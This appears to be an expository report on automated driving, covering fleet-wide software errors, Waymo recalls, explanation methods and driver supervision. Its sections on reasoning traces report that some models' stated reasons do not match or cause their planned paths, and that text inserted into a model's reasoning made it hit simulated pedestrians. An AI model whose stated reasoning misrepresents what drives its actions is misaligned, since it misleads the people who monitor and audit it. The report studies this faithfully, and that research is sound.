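Accumulation models represent the choice between pulling out into traffic and waiting with two boundaries instead of one. In the studies that Bontje and colleagues reviewed, drivers turning across traffic or overtaking weighed both the other car's distance and the time until it would arrive. Models of overtaking fitted better if drivers who were already travelling fast started closer to the boundary for going, which means they needed less evidence that the gap was safe before pulling out.

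Merging is harder still, because each driver's action changes what the other will do. A driver edges towards the gap, the car behind slows, and the gap becomes large enough. If the car behind speeds up instead, the first driver drops back. A policy that predicts the other car's path without allowing for its own influence will tend to wait too long or force its way in. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026) reports that federal investigators reviewed 16 crashes involving Avride, a robotaxi company. Avride's cars had moved into occupied lanes, failed to slow behind other cars and hit stationary objects, even though each had a person monitoring it. The investigators wrote of possible "inappropriate assertiveness".

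*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) examines everyday choices in which a traffic rule conflicts with other good reasons. The researchers interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry, in fields including motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology. They began with open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and identified 13 kinds of reason in the answers, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, comfort, efficiency and local custom. One specialist wanted vehicles to leave extra room wherever something blocks the view, which would cover a child behind a parked car.

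The specialists then watched a video of an automated car taking a commuter to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, on a road where solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane. That lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight. The researchers asked them what would happen next and why.

Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Others expected the commuter to lose patience, take over and pass. Some also volunteered what the car *should* do, and only one, the group's legal specialist, said it should stay behind. The rest favoured crossing the line, because following closely could distress the cyclist, frustrate passengers and hold up traffic. They treated safety as non-negotiable but thought obeying the law depended on the circumstances. One specialist thought it safer to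 avoid crossing the line, while another thought it safer to keep traffic moving.

These interviews are better evidence of which reasons matter than of how to rank them. The sample was small, and because the interviewers mainly asked for predictions, the apparent majority for crossing includes only people who offered an opinion. Some of the disagreement was about facts. One specialist noted that British drivers may cross a solid line to pass a slow enough cyclist, and others assumed the car would have a human driver to fall back on.

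The case shows a limit of imitation, because a recording of a driver crossing the line captures the movement but not the reason for it. If most such recordings involve cyclists, a policy might learn to give cyclists room, or it might learn that solid lines matter less when something slow is ahead. Both lessons fit the recordings, but the second could lead the policy to cross a solid line to pass a tractor just before a bend.

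### Comparing the two

| | Human driver | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Looks in one direction at a time and gets tired | Processes all its sensors continuously, but may rely on the wrong cue |
| Speed of response | Often a second or more, depending on the situation | Updates its command many times a second, but may take longer to recognise a hazard |
| Use of context | Draws on general knowledge of people and places | Draws on whatever its sensors and training captured |
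| Novelty | Can reason from experience outside driving | May behave unpredictably far from its training data |
| Consistency | Varies between people and from day to day | Responds alike to like inputs while the software stays the same |
| Learning from one event | Can adapt at once, but only that person learns | Usually needs a new release, which can then reach every car |

Attention is perhaps the clearest advantage of learned policies over human drivers. Bontje and colleagues describe a model of real crashes and near-crashes that fitted better when looming counted for less during glances away from the road. In another study, mental load weakened pedestrians' response to evidence when they were deciding when to cross. A learned policy isn't distracted by a phone, but causal confusion can still lead it to rely on the wrong parts of a scene, even when it processes the whole scene.

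The network's command rate can overstate its advantage in speed. At 36 commands a second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves about 40 centimetres between commands, compared with 21 metres during the simulated driver's 1.4 seconds. But a new command does not always reflect a new judgement. If the network needs a second of images to register that the car ahead is stopping, the first 36 commands may all be to carry on.

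Schumann and colleagues note that driving datasets often contain too little collision avoidance for a model to learn how people do it. Most human drivers have had little practice at it either, but in an emergency they can draw on knowledge from outside driving, such as that a loose mattress on a roof rack may blow off. A vision-language-action model has some of this knowledge too, but may not use it when planning a path.

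People can also learn from very few events. In a Canadian simulator study that Schumann and colleagues used, 52 participants each faced three situations in which another car failed to give way. Their response times and collision rates changed so much with repetition that Schumann's team used only each person's first response. A policy with fixed weights would respond the same way all three times.

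It is difficult to measure how differently people and automated cars behave in ordinary traffic, partly because of the data. Many researchers use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recordings from Waymo's cars. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared it with independent recordings of Level 4 cars in Phoenix, Arizona. The Phoenix cars behaved in ways outside the range of the Waymo dataset when they left traffic lights, followed other cars and changed lanes. A comparison based only on the public dataset could therefore make automated driving look more uniform than it is.

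### Errors shared across a fleet

Human errors come largely from distraction, impairment and haste, and they vary from one driver to the next. A policy's error can recur in every vehicle that runs the same software. Suppose a thousand vehicles each come to a flooded road, with a 1% chance of driving in. If they have independent human drivers, about ten will drive in. If they all run the same policy and face identical scenes, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all will. The average is ten in both cases, but a mass failure is far more likely with the shared policy. Real fleets fall between these two cases because light, water depth and speed vary.

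On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio, Texas, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). On 20 April, another empty Waymo car entered a flooded road in the city. The Dallas Observer put its speed at roughly 40 miles per hour. Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later.

The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo filed a recall on 30 April covering 3,791 cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, said the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* describes the software as having recognised the hazard. If so, the main fault was in how the car responded to the water, not in detecting it. The recall notice, as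 these outlets report it, does not identify whether a learned component, a written rule or something else made the car continue.

As a stopgap, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps. IBTimes UK reports that every affected car had this update by 20 April, the day of the Salado Creek incident. In early May, a Waymo in Austin made the opposite mistake by blocking traffic in front of water that drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, according to witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. The update may have made the car too cautious, though one incident cannot establish that. Waymo paused service in six cities later that month after videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, the Dallas Observer reports.

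People also drive into floodwater, and a regulator cannot correct them all through a recall. Automated cars that share software can share an error, but the company can also restrict or correct thousands of them within days. It is harder to find a correction that works in every city and does not create a new problem. A person can judge the depth of the water against a kerb or watch the car ahead go through, whereas Waymo's interim measures mostly kept its cars away from places and weather where they might encounter floodwater.

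In June, Waymo recalled its fleet of more than 3,800 cars again, this time because they might drive onto closed freeways (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that several cars had driven past ramp-closure signs.

Human errors are not fully independent either. Most of the simulator drivers who met the oncoming car at the middle angle crashed, presumably because they shared expectations and limits on planning. But errors are less correlated among human drivers than among cars running the same software release, and the gap is largest in situations that people find easy but the release handles poorly.

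### Whether a car should drive like a person

Many developers want automated cars to be human-like. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*. Other road users expect certain behaviour, such as a slight change of speed that offers someone a gap, so a car that behaves this way is easier to understand. Human drivers also use unwritten knowledge that traffic law leaves out.

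Predictability matters for safety. A car that brakes hard at every amber light may be obeying a cautious rule, but a driver behind who expects it to go through could hit it. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* proposes using surprise to measure how predictable a road user is, both during development and while the car is driving. This is more useful than asking whether a car seems human, because it directly tests the predictability that makes human-like driving safer.

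Predictability can also be a disadvantage, because other drivers may exploit it. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) investigates whether people leave less room when they cut in front of automated cars than when they cut in front of human drivers. If they do, a car that reliably yields could have more close encounters, and its developers might have to make it more assertive.

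A stronger objection is that people often drive badly. Wang and colleagues point out that drivers run red lights and may make different decisions in the same situation. Their main results, from the CARLA simulator, are a 41.8% larger minimum time gap to other vehicles and smoother movement, which are measures of good driving rather than of resemblance to people. Designers have no reason to copy a human's 1.4-second delay or urge to hurry when late for a meeting, even if both would make the car drive more like a person.

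Developers face a harder decision about habits that are common, illegal and sometimes useful. One specialist interviewed by Suryana and colleagues said that automated cars should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore it. The same specialist thought the cars should exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. Both positions are defensible, but a policy that imitates local drivers would learn both habits unless its developers removed one from the training data or penalised it.

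## Why a learned decision is opaque, and what explanation methods recover

A developer who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour from a policy first has to find out what triggers it. Suppose a driverless car slows down as it nears a crossing where a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. The same movement could be a response to the pedestrian, to the car ahead, which is also braking, or to the crossing itself, if the policy has learned to slow down at crossings whether or not anyone is there.

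### Three kinds of opacity

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity, which have different remedies. A system can be opaque because a company or government keeps it secret, because most people lack the expertise to read code, or because machine learning on a useful scale works in a way that does not match human reasoning.

Disclosure could remove the opacity that comes from secrecy. Outsiders don't know how heavily Waymo's training penalises driving close to a pedestrian, but somebody at Waymo presumably does, and a court could order the company to disclose the figure. If the obstacle is a lack of expertise, people could learn the subject or hire an expert.

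Neither remedy removes the third kind of opacity. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model, has ten billion parameters, which anyone can download. Reading one per second would take more than 300 years, and the reader would still not know why the car slowed down. Specialists with full access to the model disagree about whether its stated reasons affect its driving. Only research can reduce this kind of opacity, and it may not eliminate it.

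*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) makes a related distinction between systems that are opaque in practice and systems that are opaque in principle. A model may be opaque in practice because it has too many connections for a competent person to examine, or because its developers retrain it before anyone can finish a review. Wood and Rebera think that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are also opaque in principle. This seems too strong, since they include systems whose mathematics nobody understands yet, and research could change that. Retraining may be the harder problem for driving, because a fleet that gets new software every few weeks could always be running a version that nobody has finished studying.

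The philosopher Mihály Héder describes opacity as a relation between engineers and the things they build. A human driver can see the situation before deciding, but engineers have to settle a car's behaviour in advance, without knowing which situations it will meet or exactly how the finished machine will respond. This is difficult partly because software runs on hardware, inside a vehicle, on a street, and these layers affect each other in ways that no design document covers. For example, a hot processor slows down, so a car might recognise the same pedestrian a little less well on a hot afternoon. In one of Héder's thought experiments, two cars differ only in colour, and the pale grey one has more accidents than the bright yellow one because pedestrians notice it less.

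Hand-written software has these problems too, so they don't explain what is special about a learned policy. They still limit any explanation of the network, which would leave out the heat, the paint and the pedestrian's choice to jump left or right. Disclosure would not close this gap, because the engineers lack this knowledge too. Héder suggests testing cars with people to see which cars they can predict.

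### Human drivers are opaque too

Nobody can read a human driver's reasons from the brain either, and people often get the causes of their own actions wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nearly all denied, when asked, that position could have affected their choice. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice the swap, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

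A driver who says she slowed down for the pedestrian could be making the same kind of mistake. If an explanation has to give the true cause, people's explanations often fail too, and it would be unfair to hold only machines to that standard. A policy is even easier to study in one respect, because an engineer can run it through roughly the same crossing thousands of times with the pedestrian removed and no memory of earlier runs, which is impossible with a human driver.

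However, listeners usually want more from a driver than a cause. She can answer further questions, such as whether she saw the pedestrian before the car ahead braked, and a listener can check her answers against each other and against a witness. She also shares norms with the listener. If she says that the pedestrian looked about to step out, the listener understands why that is a good reason, and can expect her to slow down for a child who looks the same way. She can also be blamed, and could lose her licence or her friends' trust, so she has a reason to drive and answer carefully. A language model can also answer further questions, but it doesn't face these penalties if its answers are false.

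Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about military systems, add that people with good judgement notice morally relevant details that no rulebook lists. This is a reason to keep people involved, but it does not make them transparent. On this account, such people see what a situation calls for without applying a rule, so they may be unable to state one afterwards.

### Maps and intermediate outputs

Engineers have five main kinds of method for investigating why a policy slowed down.

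| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention or saliency map | One scene and the network's internal calculations | A heat map over the camera image | Where the calculation was sensitive to the image |
| Readable intermediate output | One scene | Boxes, lanes or forecasts of movement | That the network extracted this information |
| Probe of internal features | Internal activity from many scenes | Features that people can try to name | That changing a feature changes the path |
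| Counterfactual replay | A recorded scene and an edited copy | Two paths | That the edited part of the scene made a difference |
| Reasoning trace | One scene | A stated reason and a path | What reason the model produced |

An attention map is built from numbers that the network computes as it runs to determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. A saliency map measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) object in *Driving the Wrong Way* that saliency methods identify where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. For example, a bright patch over a pedestrian could appear whether the policy is braking for him, steering around him or treating him as a sign that a crossing is near.

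The patch may also be in the wrong place. Motzkus and Bernhard traced individual internal features back to the camera image and found several ways the resulting maps can mislead. A feature might respond to weather or lighting, which has no particular location, or to the car's own speed, which is not in the image. In GTRS, one of the two research models they studied, the network's structure tended to produce a bright area at the centre of the image that could hide the real signal.

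A network can also give a lot of attention to an input that has little effect on its output. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained models to write out their reasoning and then plan a path. In one of these models, 19% of the final layer's attention during planning went to the reasoning. When the researchers replaced the decision in a closely related model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, that model's planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39.

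Sensitivity methods are more convincing when they detect no influence from an input. In iPad, the other model that Motzkus and Bernhard studied, the backward-facing camera had no measurable influence on the prediction, and removing it left the internal features unchanged. An engineer can reasonably conclude that the model never learned to use that camera.

An end-to-end planner need not use its readable intermediate outputs, such as a box around a pedestrian or a forecast of his path. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* that these outputs give clues to a model's understanding of a scene but little insight into its inner workings. A missing box can also mislead, because the planner might respond to traces of a pedestrian that are too weak to produce a box.

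### Looking inside the network

Probes examine the numbers that the network computes between the camera image and the path. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the whole list:

x ≈ Dz

Here *x* is the list of internal numbers for one scene, *z* is a new list in which most entries are zero, and *D* converts the new list back into the old one. Because few entries are active at once, each is more likely to stand for one thing, such as a car ahead. Researchers name an entry, which they call a feature, by looking at the scenes that activate it most. They then test it by raising or lowering its value and recomputing the path.

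Gagvani and colleagues did this with a small model that uses one camera. The features fell into four groups, which matched left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The groups identified the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, although nobody had labelled them. This accuracy is less impressive because the model receives the intended route as an input.

A harder test was whether the features that respond to a hazard also make the car brake. The researchers edited images to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian, and recorded which features changed. They then turned up each of the most responsive features by hand. This changed braking in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3% of the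 variation in the other. This alignment looks weak, though Gagvani and colleagues call it moderate. An engineer who found a "pedestrian" feature in this model could not assume that it made the car brake.

Motzkus and Bernhard had more success in linking features to decisions. GTRS gives each candidate path separate scores for things like avoiding collisions, making progress and obeying traffic lights, so they could measure which scores a feature affected. Features for a car ahead had much more influence on the collision scores when the path would have hit that car, as they should, but one of them also influenced the traffic-light score. A car close in front often means that a junction is near, so the model had apparently learned to treat the car as evidence about the light, a case of causal confusion that they found in the model's internal features.

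Engineers can switch off such a feature without retraining the model, and Motzkus and Bernhard report that suppressing features linked to errors improved driving scores. They also warn that not every feature has a clear meaning. A label such as "car ahead" is a person's summary of the scenes that activated the feature most, and it may not accurately describe what the feature does in other scenes.

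### Removing the pedestrian

When people ask why the car slowed down, they often want to know whether it would have slowed down anyway. Counterfactual replay tests this directly by changing one thing in a recorded scene and running the policy again.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes how to remove an object from camera recordings. Software outlines the object in every frame from every camera, and people correct the outlines. An image-editing model then fills the gap with plausible background and removes the object's shadows and reflections. The researchers rejected edits that left clues behind, such as the red glow of tail lights from a car that was no longer there. They kept everything else the same, including the recorded motion of the car carrying the cameras and the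 random seed, a number that fixes any chance element in the model's output.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy originally plans to be 6, 10 and 12 metres further along the road after one, two and three seconds. With the pedestrian erased, it plans to be 8, 16 and 24 metres along. The paths differ by 2, 6 and 12 metres, an average of about 6.7 metres. As a check, the engineer restores the pedestrian and erases a litter bin of similar size, and the path moves by only 0.3 metres on average.

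This shows that, for this software release and this recording, the part of the image containing the pedestrian made a large difference to the planned path. The litter bin makes it unlikely that the editing itself caused the difference. The result does not show that the policy recognised a person, since a cardboard figure might have had the same effect. The engineer would have to test separately whether the policy would slow down for someone in a wheelchair, or for the same man at night. The result also does not rule out other causes, because the policy might have slowed down only for a pedestrian and a braking car together. The replay produces only a plan, so it does not show what would have happened on the road once other people reacted.

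An unchanged path is harder to interpret. If the braking car ahead was enough to make the policy slow down, removing the pedestrian makes no difference, even though the policy might also have slowed down for him alone. The recorded motion can also hide his influence. If the automated car had begun to slow down for him before the edited clip starts, its falling speed is still among the inputs after he is removed from the images. A fairer test would remove him from an earlier moment and recompute the car's speed from there.

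Some objects matter to a driver before they affect the car's path. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) call an object active if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. They call it dormant if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second, such as a pedestrian waiting on the kerb who might step out. Objects with no plausible influence are distractors. Removing a dormant pedestrian should change nothing, so replay cannot distinguish a policy that is prepared for him from one that has missed him. To distinguish them, the engineer has to edit the scene so that the pedestrian steps into the road.

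Judging which objects are causes is hard, even with the whole scene in view. Chembu and colleagues had a large language model draft a diagram of the causes in each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the diagrams, most often by reclassifying a supposed cause as a distractor.

### Whether reasoning traces match the path

At the crossing, a vision-language-action model might produce the sentence "slow down for the pedestrian" and a path that slows the car. The sentence can be right about the scene and match the path even if it did not help produce that path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at the path.

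Yu and colleagues checked 150 traces from Alpamayo 1.5, which they ran in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged a third of the traces unreliable, mostly because part of the text did not fit the scene, such as a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane. Of the 75 traces about staying in lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lane. Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 did not match the path. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't estimate how often mismatches occur in ordinary driving. One person did most of the labelling.

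Mismatches may still be a useful warning. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that compares each trace with its path during driving. It flagged most of the unsafe mismatches but also raised many false alarms, and it cannot catch an unsafe path that matches its trace.

Manalu and colleagues found a much worse match between trace and path for the same model, Alpamayo 1.5. They checked every case in which the trace specified a move to the left or right. Alpamayo's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases, which is no better than chance. The path of AutoVLA, a research model, did so in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another.

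This result probably exaggerates the mismatch. Yu and colleagues note that a car following a bend can seem to be changing lane if a judge is given only the coordinates of its path, and their monitor became more accurate when it was also given the lane's position. A car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. Manalu and colleagues classified paths by their endpoints, so bends could account for some of the disagreement, though it is unclear how much.

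Foutter and colleagues show formally that a reasoning trace must be consistent with the scene, with itself and with the path to be faithful, but that this consistency is not sufficient, because the model could compute the path without using the text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs in which the text and the path come from the same visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. One reason for such designs is that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

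### Whether reasoning traces cause the path

To test whether a model's text affects its path, researchers change the text, keep the scene the same and see whether the path changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in the CARLA simulator for the Uber study *VLADriveBench*. As a control, they removed and reinserted each model's own text, which changed nothing.

ORION, a research model trained on data from CARLA, seemed at first to have the most faithful traces. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep going matched its action 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a trace that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This reduced the planned distance over three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. The text's meaning did not cause the reduction, because shuffling the words into nonsense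 reduced the distance by almost as much, 0.429 metres, and replacing the trace with the word "depicts" repeated over and over reduced it by 0.846 metres.

Alpamayo 1.5 behaved quite differently. On an empty road, inserting text about a pedestrian shortened its planned path, and text about accelerating lengthened it. After 5.9 seconds of driving with text about a car ahead, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than with its own text. The researchers also put obstacles in the simulated road and told the model, through inserted text, that the way was clear. The model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four. It always stopped for a stationary car that filled the lane.

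CARLA's images look unlike the real recordings Alpamayo was trained on, which probably made the model rely more on text than it otherwise would, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit. Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on Nvidia's recordings of real driving. They measured how far the path moved on average when they deleted the text, changed the decision in it, or blanked the cameras. For the two text edits, they subtracted the effect of simply paraphrasing the text.

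| Model | Text deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. The reverse was true of Alpamayo 1.5, which fits the finding from CARLA that meaning affects this model's output. Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak, since changing the decision had at most a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, because blanking the cameras removes almost all of a model's information about the road. Changing the decision still moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about two metres, which could be enough to hit something.

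The researchers also removed objects that the traces had named. The new traces no longer mentioned those objects, so the text does respond to what the cameras show. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from moving right to moving left while its path stayed about the same.

Other experiments found little or no link. Song and colleagues trained versions of a model with different inputs and tested them on planning up to three seconds ahead. A version with cameras and reasoning scored 92.38, and a version with neither scored 92.54. Removing the text about the car's motion and route lowered the score to 79.19. This is good evidence that those models extrapolated from their recent movement. It also shows a weakness in the test, since a plan that works without seeing the road cannot have needed much reasoning.

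CausalDriveBench found almost no correlation (−0.1) between models' path errors and their answers about causes, but it tested only 13 models. With so few, only a correlation above about 0.55 could be distinguished from chance, so the test could have missed a moderate link. Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's trace with contradictory ones in a single scene, and the model's path did not change. One scene cannot outweigh the larger experiments, but it suggests that the trace's influence on the path varies with the situation.

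These results suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's text has a limited influence, which is greatest when the images are unfamiliar or the hazard is easy to miss. Training seems to matter, since Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1 and attribute the difference to later training that rewarded agreement between text and action. But rewarding good paths alone does not ensure good reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 pairs of outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, and the paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

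A stronger link between the text and the path is not always safer, because a false sentence can then cause a crash, as it did when the researchers told Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. Text that doesn't affect the path is harmless but useless as an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking the text for errors before it reaches the part of the model that plans the path, or limiting its influence on safety-critical decisions. None of these experiments tested the software in Waymo's or Tesla's cars.

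### Who the explanation is for

Engineers want to know what to change. A single replay at the crossing is of limited use to them, but ten thousand replays might show that the policy slows down more reliably for pedestrians in light clothing than for those in dark clothing. Engineers can also use explanation methods that are often wrong, because they can test any correction they try.

A passenger wants to know what the car is about to do and whether to worry. An on-screen message such as "Slowing for a pedestrian" is enough if it is true and appears in time. If the message doesn't reflect why the car braked, the passenger could come to believe that the car handles pedestrians better than it does. Drivers already form their own theories of how their cars work, and a fluent but unfaithful explanation may make those theories less accurate.

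A tendency across thousands of scenes can suggest a cause, but investigators need to know what made a difference in one particular event. Replaying that event can help only if they have the exact software release and the inputs the car received, which depends partly on what the car's data recorder kept.

A court may not need to know how the network worked to decide whether the car's conduct met a legal standard and who is responsible for it. If a car hits a clearly visible pedestrian in daylight, the verdict might not depend on which feature failed. But if the cause is disputed, both sides need enough access to run their own tests, and the company's secrecy again becomes an obstacle.

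Reasoning traces could be particularly misleading in court because they read like testimony but can't be cross-examined. If a trace from before a collision contained "The road is clear", it would sound like a driver admitting a mistake, even though the sentence may have affected the car's path no more than ORION's repeated "depicts" did. Before relying on the sentence, a court should hear from an expert who has changed it, rerun the model and measured whether the car would have driven differently.

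## The person in the driver's seat

Researchers can replay a scene to find out what a policy was responding to, but a supervising driver has to decide while the car is moving. When driver assistance makes a mistake, the driver must notice it, judge that the system will not correct it, and brake or steer in time. Opacity makes that judgment especially hard.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary queue. Its stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. Gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 150 metres, firm braking at 5 takes 90, and emergency braking at 7 takes about 64. If the car passes the 150-metre point without slowing, it may have failed to detect the queue, or it may be about to brake late and firmly. A driver who waits until the 90-metre point to find out has about 26 metres, or 0.9 seconds,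 in which to start emergency braking.

A passenger worried about a human driver can check whether he is looking at the queue ahead, or warn him. A driver supervising an automated car has at most a screen to check, and an end-to-end system can display the queue correctly and still not brake for it. Taking over early is safer, but then the driver never learns whether the car would have braked. Past experience is a limited guide, because a driving policy can handle a junction for months and then fail there after a change in lighting or a new software release.

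### How drivers explain their cars

Drivers form their own theories to explain what their cars do. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US drivers, including 12 Tesla drivers, who had owned cars with driver assistance for at least six months. Many of their theories were about what the car could "see". One driver thought his car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it could not see the road beyond. Another said his car avoided only things that looked like traffic cones. A third had watched his car swerve around a deer, but also drive straight through large boxes and potholes.

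Drivers' theories about the system's behavior can be useful even if they are wrong about the mechanism, since drivers can use them to anticipate where they may need to step in. One participant avoided using the system on crowded tourist streets. But drivers can do little to check a theory, and a wrong one could direct their attention to the wrong places. Several participants described phantom braking, in which the car slows sharply for no visible reason. One suspected that the shadows of overpasses caused it. If she is mistaken, she may be alert at every overpass and less prepared elsewhere.

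Only one of the 16 described using a button that sends a recording to the manufacturer's engineers, and he never learned what they did with it. Only one could supply her Tesla's data logs, which she got because California residents have a right to request them.

One driver interviewed said her car abruptly returned control to her when the lane markings disappeared at roadworks. Perry and Ammari argue that it is unclear who is accountable in such cases, because the driver may have been monitoring badly or the system may have warned too late. Their sample was small, included only three women, and was recruited partly through social media and at charging stations, so it cannot show how common these experiences are.

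### Attention, trust and takeover times

One of the drivers interviewed was so wary that he was always about to grab the wheel, and he found this exhausting. Most people cannot keep up that level of attention. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Supervising a good driving system is similar, because the driver spends long periods watching for an error that hardly ever comes.

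Drivers also relax as they get used to a system. In 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a four-week study of 20 volunteers. Ten drove a Volvo that could steer within its lane as well as control its speed. After a month, drivers using this feature were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but the change is large.

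Paying better attention may not be enough to make drivers intervene. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes before the car in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object, despite instructions about the system's limits or reminders to supervise. Victor's team concluded that these drivers saw the hazard but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

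Research on takeover times mostly concerns fallback users, who may look away until the ADS asks them to drive. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people received such requests at motorway speed when nothing urgent was happening. The median time to resume control was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds, long enough for a car at 30 metres per second to travel over 770 metres. These times are long partly because nobody had to hurry. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster in urgent situations and after practice, and more slowly when they had been using a handheld device.

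These figures are a poor guide to how a supervising driver will cope. The takeover studies usually measure response time from an alert, but driver assistance can fail without giving one. A person who responds to an alarm in two seconds might take much longer to notice a problem without one. A fast takeover may also be a bad one if the driver grips the wheel before working out what is happening.

### What monitoring can detect

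Carmakers monitor drivers mainly with steering-wheel sensors and cabin cameras. The wheel sensors detect touch or turning force, which indicates that a hand is present but not what the driver is thinking about. One driver in Perry and Ammari's study rested his elbow on the armrest to keep a constant pull on the wheel, and sometimes switched the system off by flinching. The cameras estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and whether the eyes are closed. They can detect a long look at a phone, and should be able to detect sleep.

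Driver monitoring does not always work. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's system works. Some drivers also deceive the sensors. SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) notes several documented tricks for fooling both the steering-wheel and camera checks.

Even a perfect camera would detect only where a driver is looking. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for driver assistance, acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement, such as daydreaming. Victor's experiments suggest that a driver can also be looking at a hazard and thinking about it, yet still believe that the car is about to brake, which no gaze measurement would reveal.

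### Steering together or taking turns

Designers could instead keep drivers physically involved. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel all the time. In traded control, the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough on the wheel, then gives up control completely and resumes steering after the driver eases off. They used the comparison to evaluate meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person able to answer for it.

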